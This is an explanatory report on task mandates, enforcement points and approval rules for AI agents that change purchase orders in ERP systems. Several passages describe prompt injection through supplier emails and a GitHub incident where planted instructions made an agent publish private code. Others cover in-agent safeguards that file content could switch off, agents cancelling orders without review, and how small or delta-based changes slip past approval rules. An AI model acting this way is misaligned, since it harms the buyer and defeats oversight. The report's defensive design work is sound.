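# Task mandates and dual authority for AI agents that change purchase orders

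## Purchase orders and the agents that change them

A purchase order is a document in which a buyer orders goods or services and states the price, quantity, date and place. Once the supplier accepts it, the buyer is committed to paying. Companies usually keep their orders in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also holds their supplier, stock and accounting records. Orders often change after the buyer sends them, because a supplier runs late, a factory needs more parts or a price goes up. Purchasing staff used to make nearly all of these changes themselves, but some companies now give part of the work to AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) chooses steps and carries them out through tools.

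An agent that can change a purchase order can affect how much the company owes. Two controls limit this power. A task mandate is a revocable record of what an agent may do for a stated task, within what limits and until when. Dual authority requires a second authorised party, independent of the first, to approve a sensitive change before it takes effect. Both extend controls that purchasing departments already apply to their own staff.

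### From order to payment

Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation (*13.302-1 General*), federal purchase orders must specify the quantity of supplies or scope of services, a delivery date, inspection arrangements, delivery terms and any discounts offered, and they generally carry a fixed price. A private company's order looks much the same. In the invented example used throughout this report, a buyer orders 2,000 pump seals at €40 each, €80,000 in total, due at the buyer's plant on 1 March.

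Such an order usually starts as a requisition, an internal request from whoever needs the goods. Once the requisition is approved, the purchasing department turns it into an order and sends it to the supplier. Under a European standard for electronic ordering from the association OpenPeppol, the supplier may accept the order, reject it, or accept it with changes if an earlier contract allows for them. Acceptance gives the order the status of a contract, so changing it also has legal effects, but either side can still propose a change. If the supplier refuses a change the buyer proposes, the original order stands. If the supplier proposes a change, say because the seals will be two weeks late, the buyer either accepts by sending an order change or cancels the order. Under this standard, a supplier's proposal changes nothing until the buyer answers it. Companies now use AI agents to prepare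 that answer, and sometimes to give it.

When the seals arrive, the warehouse records a receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department checks it before paying. In a two-way match, the ERP system compares the invoice with the order. In a three-way match, it also compares the invoice with the receipt. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* gives the example of a company that orders five machines at 8,000 each and gets an invoice for five at 8,100. The quantity matches the receipt, and the price is 1.25% too high. The invoice passes because the company tolerates 8% on the unit price and 15% on the line total. In another Microsoft example, a wireless mouse ordered at 40 is invoiced at 41, and the system flags the invoice because the 2.5% increase exceeds the 2% tolerance. The accounts department can still process a flagged invoice unless the company requires approval for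 mismatches.

Under the 8% and 15% tolerances, an invoice for the seals at €44 each fails the unit price check because it is 10% above the order. If somebody first changes the price on the order to €44, the same invoice matches exactly and the company pays €88,000.

The order quantity affects a three-way match less directly, because the match compares the invoiced quantity with the receipt and not with the order. If the supplier ships 2,500 seals and the warehouse books in all of them, the quantity check passes. The line total reveals the surplus, because the invoice shows €100,000 against €80,000 on the order, which is 25% over. If the order quantity is changed to 2,500, that check passes as well. Invoice matching protects the buyer against a wrong invoice, but it relies on the order being correct.

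### What can change, and what it can cost

An order change is any alteration of a purchase order after the buyer has issued it. The table shows the usual changes, using the order for pump seals as an example.

| Change | Example | Harm if the change is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | 1 March becomes 1 April | The plant may run out of seals and stop; too early a date ties up cash and storage |
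| Quantity | 2,000 becomes 2,500 | €20,000 of stock that nobody needs; a cut can leave the plant short |
| Price | €40 becomes €44 | €8,000 more for the same seals |
| Delivery address | Another site replaces the plant | The goods go astray or somebody steals them, and the invoice still comes |
| Supplier | Another firm takes over the order | An unvetted firm or an unsuitable part; two deliveries if the first order stays open |

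Some of these harms come from error and some from fraud. The *Potential Scheme* guide to change order abuse, from the anti-corruption organisation IACRC, describes a contractor who colludes with officials to win a contract with a very low bid, knowing that they will soon approve a change that raises the price. IACRC adds that change orders often get less scrutiny than the original award. The inspector general of the US Department of Defense (DoD OIG) lists the same scheme among its fraud indicators. Both sources deal mainly with negotiated contracts rather than orders for pump seals, but the same weakness exists wherever a company checks the first version of an order closely and later versions lightly. The inspector general of the General Services Administration, the US government's central purchasing agency (GSA OIG), lists as red flags purchase orders that appear altered and delivery documents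 that show an address other than the specified site. Redirected deliveries are a particular risk for a company that relies on a two-way match, since it can pay the invoice without any record that the goods arrived.

A supplier's record is separate from the purchase order. It holds the supplier's name, contacts and bank details, and the company uses it for every order it places with that supplier. A false bank account in the record can divert payment for a correct order. Invoice matching does not prevent this, because the checks in Microsoft's examples compare prices and quantities and do not cover the account that receives the money. An agent that may change orders does not need the right to change supplier records, so a company can withhold it.

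### How ERP systems controlled changes before agents

ERP systems restricted order changes long before anyone connected a language model to them. *Purchase Authorization*, a help text from the Swedish ERP maker IFS, describes a system in which an order stays "Planned" until the required people have authorised it. A rule selects them by amount, supplier, buyer, project and similar criteria. In one example, an order between $2,500 and $4,999 needs one manager's approval, while a $7,500 order with the same supplier needs approval from two managers, one after the other. The authorisation rule also covers change orders, which an employee prepares as separate documents. The system adds the change to the purchase order only after the authorisers have agreed.

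How much this catches depends on the settings. According to IFS's *Enter Purchase Order Authorization Rule*, the company decides whether a rule applies to original orders, change orders or both, and whether it counts the full value of the changed order or only the "delta", the change in value since the last revision. On the delta setting, the system ignores the rule for any change that lowers the value or leaves it the same, as when, in IFS's example, only delivery information changes. Moving the seals to 1 April or to another address adds nothing to the €80,000, so nobody has to authorise it unless the company has switched on a separate setting that applies the rule to zero-value changes.

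Small price increases can escape a rule in the same way. Suppose the rule applies from €5,000 and somebody raises the price of the seals from €40 to €42. The changed order is worth €84,000, but the delta is only €4,000. Since IFS measures the delta from the last revision, each increase in a series like this would apparently escape the rule. Another option lets an automatic job write new prices from a supplier agreement into orders that managers have already authorised.

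SAP, the German company whose ERP systems many large firms use, calls its equivalent the flexible workflow. SAP's *Defining Workflows In Sourcing and Procurement* describes approval that a company can make automatic or require in one or more steps, each with its own approvers. If somebody then changes the order's total value, approval restarts by default, though SAP also explains how to turn off the restart for a particular field. A company can choose additional fields that trigger a new approval, or install its own logic to override the standard settings. So one SAP customer may require fresh approval for a change that another allows without it.

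Under an older SAP mechanism, a large increase can stay within the rules. SAP's *Changes After the Start of the Release Procedure* describes a user with authority for orders between $1,000 and $120,000. He orders ten cameras at $1,000 each, then raises the number to 100. The order grows from $10,000 to $100,000 but stays within the same band. The system assigns the same approval route again and issues a warning. It stops him with an error only in another case, when he tries to charge a machine to a cost centre instead of the project that was to pay for it.

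Software can also change orders automatically without AI. In business software from the US company Workday, a supplier's electronic acknowledgment of an order can create a change order. The buyer can set rules that stop the system from creating the change order or from issuing it automatically.

### What the agents do now

Automation of that kind depends on structured data, but many suppliers send emails and PDF files instead. A language model can work out from such a message which order it concerns and what the supplier wants. The agent then acts by making a tool call, a single request to another system such as "set the quantity of order X to 2,500". Reading outside mail also exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in material the agent will read to get the model to follow it as an instruction.

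What follows about current products comes from the companies that sell or use them, and none of their accounts gives an error rate.

The Danish wholesaler Lemvigh-Müller, which deals in steel, plumbing, heating and electrical products, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. Around 60% of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents. The company processes confirmations with three agents that run on SAP's technology. One sorts incoming emails, another extracts prices, quantities and delivery dates from the PDF files, and the third compares these with the order in the ERP system. The process continues automatically if they match; otherwise, the third agent flags the order for further handling. According to SAP, the company went from idea to working agents in ten weeks, after earlier attempts at automation had disappointed it.

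The figure of 175,000 is the company's total. The agents handle only some of those orders, because Lemvigh-Müller has started with selected inboxes and business areas. It expects to free the equivalent of three to four full-time employees, and says it is too early to measure the effect on errors. A manager at the company says the agents "update the data almost immediately", which is hard to reconcile with a process in which every deviation waits for a person. He may mean confirmed dates rather than the terms of the order.

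An agent from the US software company ServiceNow goes beyond reading and proposes changes. *Review the define PO exception mitigation strategy workflow* (2026) describes a workflow for delivery exceptions, such as when a supplier cannot deliver the full quantity on time. The agent calculates the shortfall, looks for order lines with other suppliers that could fill it, and presents options to the buyer. It then creates change requests that combine the supplier's proposed changes with the plan the buyer has approved. The workflow is active by default, and its access to data depends on the user on whose behalf it runs.

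ServiceNow's *Identify and execute mitigation strategies for purchase order exceptions* (2026) lists the agent's tools. One fetches the details of the exception, one searches for orders that the buyer could edit, and one creates the change requests. All are labeled "Autonomous", including the one that creates change requests. The label suggests that the buyer gives approval earlier, in the exchange with the agent, and that the tool call does not require a second approval. However, the tool only creates a request for a revision, and the order has not yet changed at that point.

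The agents in Business Central, Microsoft's ERP system for smaller companies, pause at set points for a person to step in. They handle purchase invoices and sales orders, not purchase orders, but the same pauses would suit agents that change purchase orders. Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities* says the agents stop for a person to review incoming and outgoing emails, confirm contact or vendor information, confirm draft documents, and resolve problems such as missing data or an out-of-stock item. An icon on the document marks each field the agent has modified, and it is orange where the agent's confidence is low.

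Microsoft's separate agent for purchase orders, the Procurement Agent, is still in preview. It reads suppliers' emails and detects changes in quantity, unit of measure, price and delivery date, as well as confirmations and cancellations, according to Microsoft's *Review and apply purchase order changes received in vendor emails*. The purchaser sees the original email beside the current order and the proposed changes, and can apply the changes line by line or use the "Apply all suggestions" button to apply them to every order the email mentions.

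To help with the decision, the agent labels each change "Has impact" or "No impact". Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* defines impact by the effect on inventory, production schedules and customer deliveries. A higher price for the seals affects none of these, so a "No impact" change may still raise the cost of the order.

Farmlands, a farmer-owned cooperative in New Zealand, uses this agent. It summarises the changes suppliers request, and staff approve them. Microsoft's *Reinventing source-to-pay with agentic ERP* reports that the agent automates half of the cooperative's email about purchase orders and should save about 20 hours a week.

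Microsoft's descriptions conflict on whether the purchaser or the agent applies changes to an order. In the product documentation, the purchaser reviews each change and applies it. In Microsoft's training unit *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*, the agent itself marks an order as confirmed when the supplier confirms it and cancels the order when the supplier cannot fulfil it. If the seal supplier wrote to decline the order, the agent described in the training unit would cancel it without waiting for the purchaser to review the cancellation, as the documentation requires.

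## What a task mandate is

Suppose the supplier warns that the pump seals may arrive late. The purchasing manager wants an agent to agree on a new delivery date with the supplier and change nothing else about the order. She can record this as a task mandate with the following parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | On whose behalf the agent acts | The buying company, through its purchasing manager |
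| Agent | Which agent may act | The agent that reads the plant's supplier mail |
| Task and purpose | What the work is, and what it is for | Agree a new delivery date for the seals, so that the plant does not run out |
| Permitted actions | Which kinds of tool call the agent may make | Read the order; change its delivery date |
| Limits | How far each action may go | This order only; no date after 15 March |
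| Duration | When the mandate ends | When the seals arrive, or on 15 March at the latest |
| Revocability | Whether the principal can end it early | The manager can withdraw it at any time |

Under this mandate the agent may move the delivery to 10 March. It may not change the price, touch another order, or change this one after the seals have arrived. The purpose also rules out some changes that satisfy every limit. For example, if the plant has stock only until 5 March and the agent accepts 15 March because the supplier asked, the date is within the limit but the change does not serve the mandate's purpose. Software can compare a date with a limit much more easily than it can check whether a change serves a purpose, so the mandate has to rely mostly on its limits.

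### How recent papers define a mandate

The phrase "task mandate" has no standard definition. Several papers from 2026 use the word "mandate" alone, and they differ on how much the mandate record must contain.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines a mandate most broadly, as a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf, covering goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. At a minimum, the principal must have created the record as an act of authorisation, the agent's behaviour must originate from it, and the principal must be able to revoke it. A thermostat's setting qualifies because the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change or clear the setting at will. A setting that only adjusts a service the system already provides does not qualify. By the same reasoning, a planner who tells an ERP system to reorder seals whenever stock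 falls to 500 has probably given it a minimal mandate. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) requires a more detailed mandate, which a human approver signs to limit what an agent can do with a login credential. It specifies which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may pass work to other agents, and when the mandate expires. Ganesan designed this for coding agents and has not built the full design. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) also requires a signature, but includes a stated purpose for the work, which Ganesan's list omits. It models the record on the mandate of civil law.

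Other writers use "mandate" for something larger than a task. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation record that turns company policy into an "operational mandate" for each deployment, meaning a whole agent system in a given workflow. The consultancy Thoughtworks has company leaders write an agent's "core mandate", such as an instruction to source and buy eco-friendly office supplies.

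Ferreira's minimum is not enough for order changes. A reorder level of 500 has no end date or price limit, so a company that gave an agent nothing more could not tell afterwards whether a particular change was within the agent's authority. Ganesan's list is easier for software to check, but a reviewer also needs to know the purpose to judge whether the agent used its powers as intended.

### Roles, prompts and spending limits

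A role in an ERP system is a standing set of access rights that goes with a job. *Authorization for AI Agents* gives the example of a procurement agent that three employees use on the same morning. One wants a summary of supplier risk, another wants to raise a purchase order for lubricant, and the third wants the terms of a contract. If the agent has a single role, that role must cover everything the three could ask for, so the agent has the right to raise orders even while it is looking up a contract. Agentic Mesh, a blog about agents in companies, describes a role that makes an agent eligible for work and a separate, short-lived authorisation that lets it carry out a particular task.

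An instruction in the prompt, the text that a company gives the model to work from, can describe a task in as much detail as a mandate. The software company Vonage advises readers to "Write the mandate in the prompt. Enforce the authority in the permissions." The permissions matter because a prompt only influences the model, so a prompt injection in a supplier's email could still get the agent to raise the price to €44. Ganesan's review of security incidents includes coding agents whose safeguards ran inside the agent, where content in the files it read could switch those safeguards off. A mandate therefore needs an enforcement point, software outside the model that allows or blocks tool calls.

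A manager's spending limit is outside the model, but it caps the amount she can commit on any purchase and doesn't specify what she asked the agent to do. If the agent works under a limit of €100,000, it could raise the price of the seals from €40 to €49, which would take the order from €80,000 to €98,000. The agent could also postpone the delivery by two months without coming any closer to the limit.

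### OAuth scopes and the PAuth test

OAuth is a common standard that lets an application act on a user's account with another service without receiving the user's password. When the user connects the application, the application requests one or more scopes, which are broad permissions such as "make transfers".

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a scope is inherently wider than a task. A user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob can only give it permission to make transfers in general. The bank does not learn that the user wanted a single transfer of that amount to that recipient. Similarly, an agent with a scope for editing purchase orders could change the price of the seals when the manager only wanted a new date.

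Narrower scopes, such as "transfers up to $500", do not solve the problem in their view. A service would need a separate scope for every combination of amount, recipient and date, and some values, such as "a quarter of my Citi balance", cannot be written into a scope in advance because they do not exist until the agent is at work. They also distinguish a general cap from authorisation for a particular task. If a company caps payments at $500 and the user says to pay $100, the agent is not authorised to pay $499.

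PAuth uses the user's description of the task as the authorisation. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software uses the program to work out which calls to expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, so the agent cannot alter it on the way to Chase. Chase divides it by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user.

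To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 95 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of security tests for agents, and added five shopping tasks of their own. They made 634 tool calls that departed from these tasks by changing an amount or a recipient, using a tool the task did not need, or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634. An OAuth scope would have allowed every call that used the right tool with the wrong values. With the tasks' original wording, PAuth let 71 of the 100 run without a question to the user. The other 29 left something out or referred the agent to a file or message. After the researchers reworded the tasks to include every detail, all 100 ran without a question.

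In these results, "blocked" means that PAuth would have asked the user whether to allow the call. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so a user who clicked yes without reading would have let any of the 634 calls through. Sharma and colleagues also describe their tasks as favourable, since most were clear and self-contained and all the necessary tools were available.

PAuth is less suited to order changes, because the agent usually learns the new date or quantity from a supplier's email. When a value depends on a language model reading a document, PAuth treats it as unpredictable and asks the user. An agent handling supplier mail would therefore have to ask about nearly every proposal, or put the supplier's figures into a new task for the buyer to sign. The mandate in the table avoids this by allowing any date up to 15 March. But the manager then accepts some of the looseness that Sharma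 and colleagues object to, since the agent may agree to 15 March when a more persistent buyer would have got 8 March.

### Signed mandates in consumer payments

Shopping agents raise a similar problem outside the company. According to Fortune (2026), investigators of a disputed purchase may match the user, the provider and the particular agent across different companies' records, yet still have nothing to show that the user authorized that task. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides for signed records of this authority, called mandates.

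According to AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it on a trusted screen, which may be a separate part of the application that does not rely on a language model. A user who is present can sign a closed mandate for a single transaction, such as the purchase of a rabbit for $150 in one example. To let the agent buy something later, the user signs an open mandate, which sets constraints. Another example covers a single pair of gold sneakers from one shop and expires after an hour. When the agent finds the sneakers, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both mandates. Whoever checks them must reject the purchase if it breaks a constraint or if they do not recognise one of the constraints.

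An open AP2 mandate has most of the parts of a task mandate, including limits and an end date. But a consumer uses it to show a merchant or payment company what the consumer wanted, which they could not otherwise know. A purchasing manager's mandate governs what happens in her own company's ERP system, where the company can install the enforcement point itself. AP2 defines mandates for checkout and payment but none for changing an order that a supplier has already accepted. It allows others to define new types, so a company could write a mandate for order changes in AP2's format, but it would still have to decide what the mandate should contain.

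### Capability, permission and authority

The differences between these records concern capability, permission, and authority. For any order change, capability is whether the agent can make it, permission is whether the ERP system will accept it from the agent's account, and authority is whether the principal has granted it for this task.

The agent in the seal example has the capability to read a price in an email and prepare a tool call that sets the price to €44. If its account has the purchasing role, it also has permission, and the ERP system accepts the call. But the agent's mandate covers only the delivery date, so it has no authority to change the price.

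The three can come apart in other ways:

- If the manager's mandate covers delivery dates but the IT department has given the agent read-only access, the agent has authority without permission. The call fails, and somebody has to change the date by hand.
- If the agent has both but mistakes an email about another order for one about the seals, it may set a wrong date that is within its limits. What it lacks is capability.
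- If the seals have arrived and the mandate has ended, the agent's login may still work. *Agents Don't Need Your Passport, They Need Your Authority* calls this "ghost execution", meaning that an agent acts with valid credentials under a mandate that has expired.

*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a case of the first kind in a scripted run where an agent selects a tool that registers invoices. The tool exists and the request has the right form, but the software blocks the call because this agent may only pass such work to an invoice clerk. The test shows that software can refuse a call because of who makes it. It does not measure how often a real model would attempt such a call.

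Published definitions of an agent's authority differ. Buiting (2026), in the master's thesis *Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI*, counts an agent's tools and data access as part of its capability, and defines authority as what the organisation formally permits. The World Economic Forum defines authority as the permissions granted to act. The Forum's definition is risky for purchase orders, because companies often grant access for convenience. A technician may give an agent the full purchasing role because that is the quickest way to get the software running, without deciding that the agent may change prices.

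Buiting found something close to this at the Dutch branch of CGI, an IT services company. Staff described well-developed rules for AI, but these did not specify what a particular system should be allowed to do. Teams often decided this through design choices and local judgement, which Buiting calls "implicit delegation". The finding comes from interviews at one company.

### The problem of broad goals

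A manager might tell an agent to "keep the plant supplied at the lowest cost", as she would an experienced buyer. Suppose the agent finds another firm that sells the seals for €36, which would save €8,000 on the order. Does the instruction authorise the agent to change supplier?

A mandate to cut costs arguably lets an agent switch to a cheaper firm, since switching is an obvious way to cut costs and people who set a goal usually expect others to choose the means. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) describes implied authority in similar terms. Somebody who tells an agent to "order my regular grocery order every Sunday" leaves it some discretion in how to complete the task.

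But the grocery order repeats a purchase the customer already knows, while a change of supplier replaces a familiar firm with one the company may never have vetted. If the first order stays open, the company may also owe €152,000 for twice as many seals as it wanted. The two halves of the instruction can also conflict, since the cheapest firm may deliver late and a stopped plant can easily lose more than €8,000. A valid login and an error-free order don't show that the agent had authority for its choice. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem*, also from a law firm, argues that disputes will depend on whether the delegation covered the specific merchant, item, price or substitute the agent chose.

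Under the definition in the table, the instruction does not authorise a change of supplier. It gives a task and a purpose but no permitted actions, limits or end date. A manager could use it as the purpose of a mandate, where it would restrict the listed actions without adding to them. An agent allowed to change delivery dates could then do so only to keep the plant supplied cheaply. If the company wants the agent to switch suppliers, it has to list that action and limit it, for example to firms it has already approved. Whether the company must pay the new supplier after an unauthorised switch is a separate legal question.

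The answer is less certain under Ferreira's wider definition. In his example, a user tells an agent to "take care of my travel", and the agent translates this into intentions to book trips, a cap on spending and a preference for punctuality. Ferreira says this translation is one of the first places where delegation can fail, because the agent's interpretation may differ from what the principal meant. An agent told to keep the plant supplied would also decide for itself whether a new supplier was acceptable, and the manager might not find out what it had decided until seeing the order.

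*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a way to keep a broad goal while leaving less to the agent's judgment. Its "agenda" sets the purposes of the work, which purpose takes priority when they conflict, the limits on what the agent may do, and when it must hand back to a person. For the seals, the manager could put supply ahead of cost and have the agent refer back to her whenever it finds a cheaper firm.

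### How broad a mandate should be

The main argument for broad mandates is that narrow ones make the agent ask too many questions. An agent that must ask before every change saves the buyer little work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about users who turn on automatic approval. In their tests, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so a user who had to confirm each call would have faced repeated questions about intermediate figures.

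Narrow mandates limit what an attacker can do after taking control of an agent, since the attacker can use every permission the agent has. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which somebody planted instructions in a public project on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read the instructions, then copied the contents of the user's private projects and published them. It could do this because a single access token covered every project the user could reach. An agent that can edit all of a company's purchase orders carries the same risk, because a malicious email from one supplier could affect orders with all the others. Narrow mandates also limit the harm from honest mistakes, since an agent that confuses two orders can do little damage if it may change only one of them.

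Tomašev and colleagues propose basing an agent's permissions on what is at stake. Agents would have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, they would receive permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. The proposal is untested, but it fits purchase orders fairly well. A buyer who notices a wrong delivery date in time can often ask the supplier to change it back, but a cancelled order may be impossible to restore if the supplier has sold the seals to somebody else.

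A mandate can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. A company like Lemvigh-Müller, with 175,000 orders a year, could hardly write a separate mandate for each. It could instead let an agent move the delivery date on any order for standard parts by up to five days, for the next three months, but give it no authority over prices, addresses or suppliers. Such a mandate would cover thousands of orders and spare buyers most routine questions. An attacker who gained control of the agent could still delay many deliveries at once, so the company would also need to limit how many orders the agent may change in a day.

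## How a mandate is written and checked

A manager can read the mandate table in the previous section, but software needs the same content in a form it can compare with a tool call. *Mandato*, by Racioppi, sets out one such form and explains how the check would work. The system is still under construction, and the paper includes a plan for testing it but no results.

### Fields, grants and the decision rule

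A Mandato mandate has eight fields. It has a unique identifier and names the principal, who may be a person, an organisation or a role such as purchasing manager. It identifies the agent down to the version of its language model, so a company that switched to a newer model would probably have to issue a new mandate. The scope lists what the agent may do, and the conditions limit the circumstances, for example to certain hours of the day. The validity period sets when the mandate starts and ends. The delegation policy states whether the agent may pass work to other agents. The last field is the principal's digital signature over all the others, so later changes can be detected.

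The conditions also include a purpose, which the software copies into its log. The decision rule does not test whether a change serves that purpose.

The scope consists of grants, and each grant has four parts:

- The tool the agent may call, such as the one that sets an order's delivery date.
- Limits on the values in the call. A limit can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, an identifier that starts in a certain way, or the presence or absence of a field.
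- An oversight class, which determines whether a matching call runs at once, waits for a person to confirm it, or meets a refusal.
- An optional quota, which caps how often the agent may use the grant or how much it may do in total.

Racioppi kept the list of possible limits short so that the software can check each one quickly and a reviewer can explain any decision in one line per limit. But some sensible rules do not fit. For example, "No later than two days before the plant runs out of seals" depends on stock figures that are not in the call, so the manager has to work out the date and write that in. One planned test will measure what share of real rules the format can express.

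When the agent makes a call, the software looks for a grant that fits. The mandate must be genuine and in force, its conditions must hold, the tool must match, the values must respect every limit, and the quota must have room left. There are three possible outcomes:

- Permit, if a fitting grant lets calls run at once.
- Escalate, if a fitting grant requires confirmation.
- Deny, in every other case.

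The agent needs a grant for everything it does. The software refuses an action if the mandate has expired, the signature cannot be verified, or the tool is not listed. No language model takes part in the decision, so a persuasive email cannot influence it.

Whoever writes the mandate has to watch for overlapping grants. Racioppi's rule, read literally from top to bottom, permits a call as soon as one grant allows it, even if another grant forbids it or requires confirmation. If a manager lets the agent edit supplier records freely and adds a separate grant forbidding changes to bank details, the rule would still let the agent change them.

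Gaps in a grant can be just as dangerous, because a limit applies only to the field it names. If one tool can edit the whole order, a grant that limits the date but not the price would allow a call that changes both. To prevent this, the grant must also require that the call omit the price field.

### A mandate for the pump seals

Suppose the purchasing manager now wants the agent to handle more than the delivery date. The order is still for 2,000 seals at €40, due on 1 March. She writes six grants that apply only to this order, each covering a change to one field.

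| Tool call | Limits | Oversight class |
|---|---|---|
| Set the delivery date | 24 February to 6 March | Runs at once |
| Set the quantity | 2,000 to 2,100 | Runs at once |
| Set the quantity | Above 2,100 | Waits for confirmation |
| Set the price | Any | Waits for confirmation |
| Set the delivery address | Any | Waits for confirmation |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Any | Refused |

Under her policy, the date may move by up to five days and the quantity may rise by up to 5%. The table lists these limits as fixed values, which she calculated from the original order.

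Suppose the supplier needs three more days. The agent asks for 4 March, which is within the permitted range, so the change runs at once. The plant then asks for 2,150 seals, 7.5% more than the original quantity. This is too large for the grant that covers small increases but fits the grant for larger ones, so the call waits for confirmation. If someone confirms it, the order comes to €86,000.

Next, the supplier asks for €46 a seal, which would raise the original order to €92,000. Under this mandate, every price change needs confirmation, even a reduction. The fourth change also needs confirmation, because it would send the seals to an address that is not on the company's list of sites. A stricter manager could have limited the address grant to the listed sites, and the software would then have rejected the call without requesting confirmation.

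The mandate also blocks some changes the manager may not have thought about. A two-week delay would move delivery to 15 March, but no grant covers a date after 6 March. No grant covers a cut to 1,900 seals either. The manager would have to make either change herself or issue a new mandate. That takes time, but she learns of the gap from a refusal rather than from an order that has already changed.

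The software would refuse a change to bank details even without the grant on them. But the grant records her decision, so a colleague who later revises the mandate can see that she ruled the change out deliberately.

### Why limits must be cumulative

Suppose the manager had instead let the agent raise the quantity by up to 5% of the current order, and the agent had added 80 seals three times.

| Increase | New quantity | Rise over the current order | Rise over the original | Order value |
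|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,080 | 4.0% | 4% | €83,200 |
| Second | 2,160 | 3.8% | 8% | €86,400 |
| Third | 2,240 | 3.7% | 12% | €89,600 |

Each increase is within the limit, but the final order is 12% larger than the one the manager approved. This can happen innocently, for example if the plant revises its forecast three times, but a dishonest supplier could also cause it by sending three emails. The IFS setting that counts only the change since the last revision has the same weakness.

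Under the mandate for the pump seals, the first increase runs at once. The second would bring the order to 2,160 seals, above the limit of 2,100, so it waits for confirmation. The limit works because the tool call states the new total. If the ERP system's tool instead took the number of units to add, a limit of 100 units per call would let the agent add 100 repeatedly. The manager would then need to set a quota of 100 extra units in total over the life of the mandate.

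The limit also has to keep its starting point. If the manager confirms 2,160 seals, the agent should not be able to add another 5% to that. Her mandate prevents this because the limit stays at 2,100 and any further increase has to wait. But the problem would return if she issued a new mandate every week and measured each limit from the current order.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions an agent may take without asking a "delegation envelope". In their account, a sequence of actions can fall outside the envelope even if every action in it is inside, because the sequence must also satisfy rules on the order of steps, the separation of duties and accumulated risk. For example, an institution may allow somebody to draft payment instructions and to approve payments, but not to do both in the same workflow. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

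Even a cumulative limit on each order does not cap the company's total exposure. An agent that may add €4,000 to each of 1,000 similar orders can commit the company to another €4 million without any confirmation. A mandate that covers many orders therefore needs a quota across all of them, and perhaps one for each supplier, since a supplier could ask for a small increase on every order it receives.

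Quotas can limit units and euros, but information is harder to count. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits how much an agent may piece together from items it is allowed to read. A purchasing agent that can read every supplier's prices could reveal to one supplier what its rivals charge, and a quota on order changes would not prevent this.

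### Passing work to another agent

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, such as arranging delivery dates with the carrier. If the delegation policy allows this, a Mandato agent can issue a sub-mandate no broader than its own mandate. The sub-mandate cannot add grants, drop conditions or last longer, and it cannot let a change run immediately if the original mandate requires confirmation first.

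The agent in the seal example could let the second agent move the date by up to three days, but not by seven, and could not let it set a price without confirmation. The software checks every mandate in the chain back to the manager's, so it rejects a sub-mandate that is too broad even if the signature is valid.

Surapani and colleagues looked for this kind of narrowing in three set-ups and found it in none. One was Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building agents, where one agent calls another under the standing permissions of its role rather than under a reduced version of what the user asked for. They based this on published documentation and did not test the service. They put together one of the other two set-ups themselves as an illustration.

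Quotas complicate the narrowing rule. Suppose an agent may add 100 units and issues two sub-mandates that each allow 100. Neither is broader than the agent's own mandate, but together they allow 200. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design question. A company could avoid the problem by making all the agents draw on one shared count, or by barring the first agent from delegating quantity changes.

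### Which changes are sensitive

Another manager might have chosen different oversight classes for the seals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also advises that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person has to approve an action.

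A company can apply this advice to an order change by asking how much money is at stake, whether it can undo the change, how much the change would help a fraudster, and how unusual it is.

| Change | Money at stake | Can the buyer undo it? | Use to a fraudster | Unusual? | Oversight class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days' delay | The cost of a stoppage, if stock runs out | Often, if the supplier can still deliver sooner | Low | No | Runs at once |
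| 80 more seals | €3,200 | Usually, until the supplier ships them | Low, unless repeated | No | Runs at once, up to 2,100 in total |
| Price of €46 | €12,000 | Only if the supplier agrees | High | Yes, a 15% rise | Waits for confirmation |
| Unlisted address | €80,000 of goods | Hardly, after dispatch | High | Yes | Waits for confirmation |
| New bank details | Every later payment to the supplier | Hardly, once the money has gone | Very high | Yes | Refused |

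The money at stake can be much larger than the change in the order's value. For example, a new delivery address doesn't change the value, but the company could lose all the goods.

The buyer can reverse a change only if the supplier agrees, and a supplier that has just obtained €46 a seal has little reason to go back to €40.

Armesto and Kolb propose a threshold that depends on risk. Before an agent acts without asking, four conditions should hold: it has understood the request, it relies on acceptable evidence, it uses a permitted method, and it has the authority to act. Software often cannot be certain of all this, so they let the agent act if

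P ≥ α(R)

where P is the probability that all four conditions hold, R is the severity of the action, and α(R) is the threshold for that severity. The threshold never falls as severity rises.

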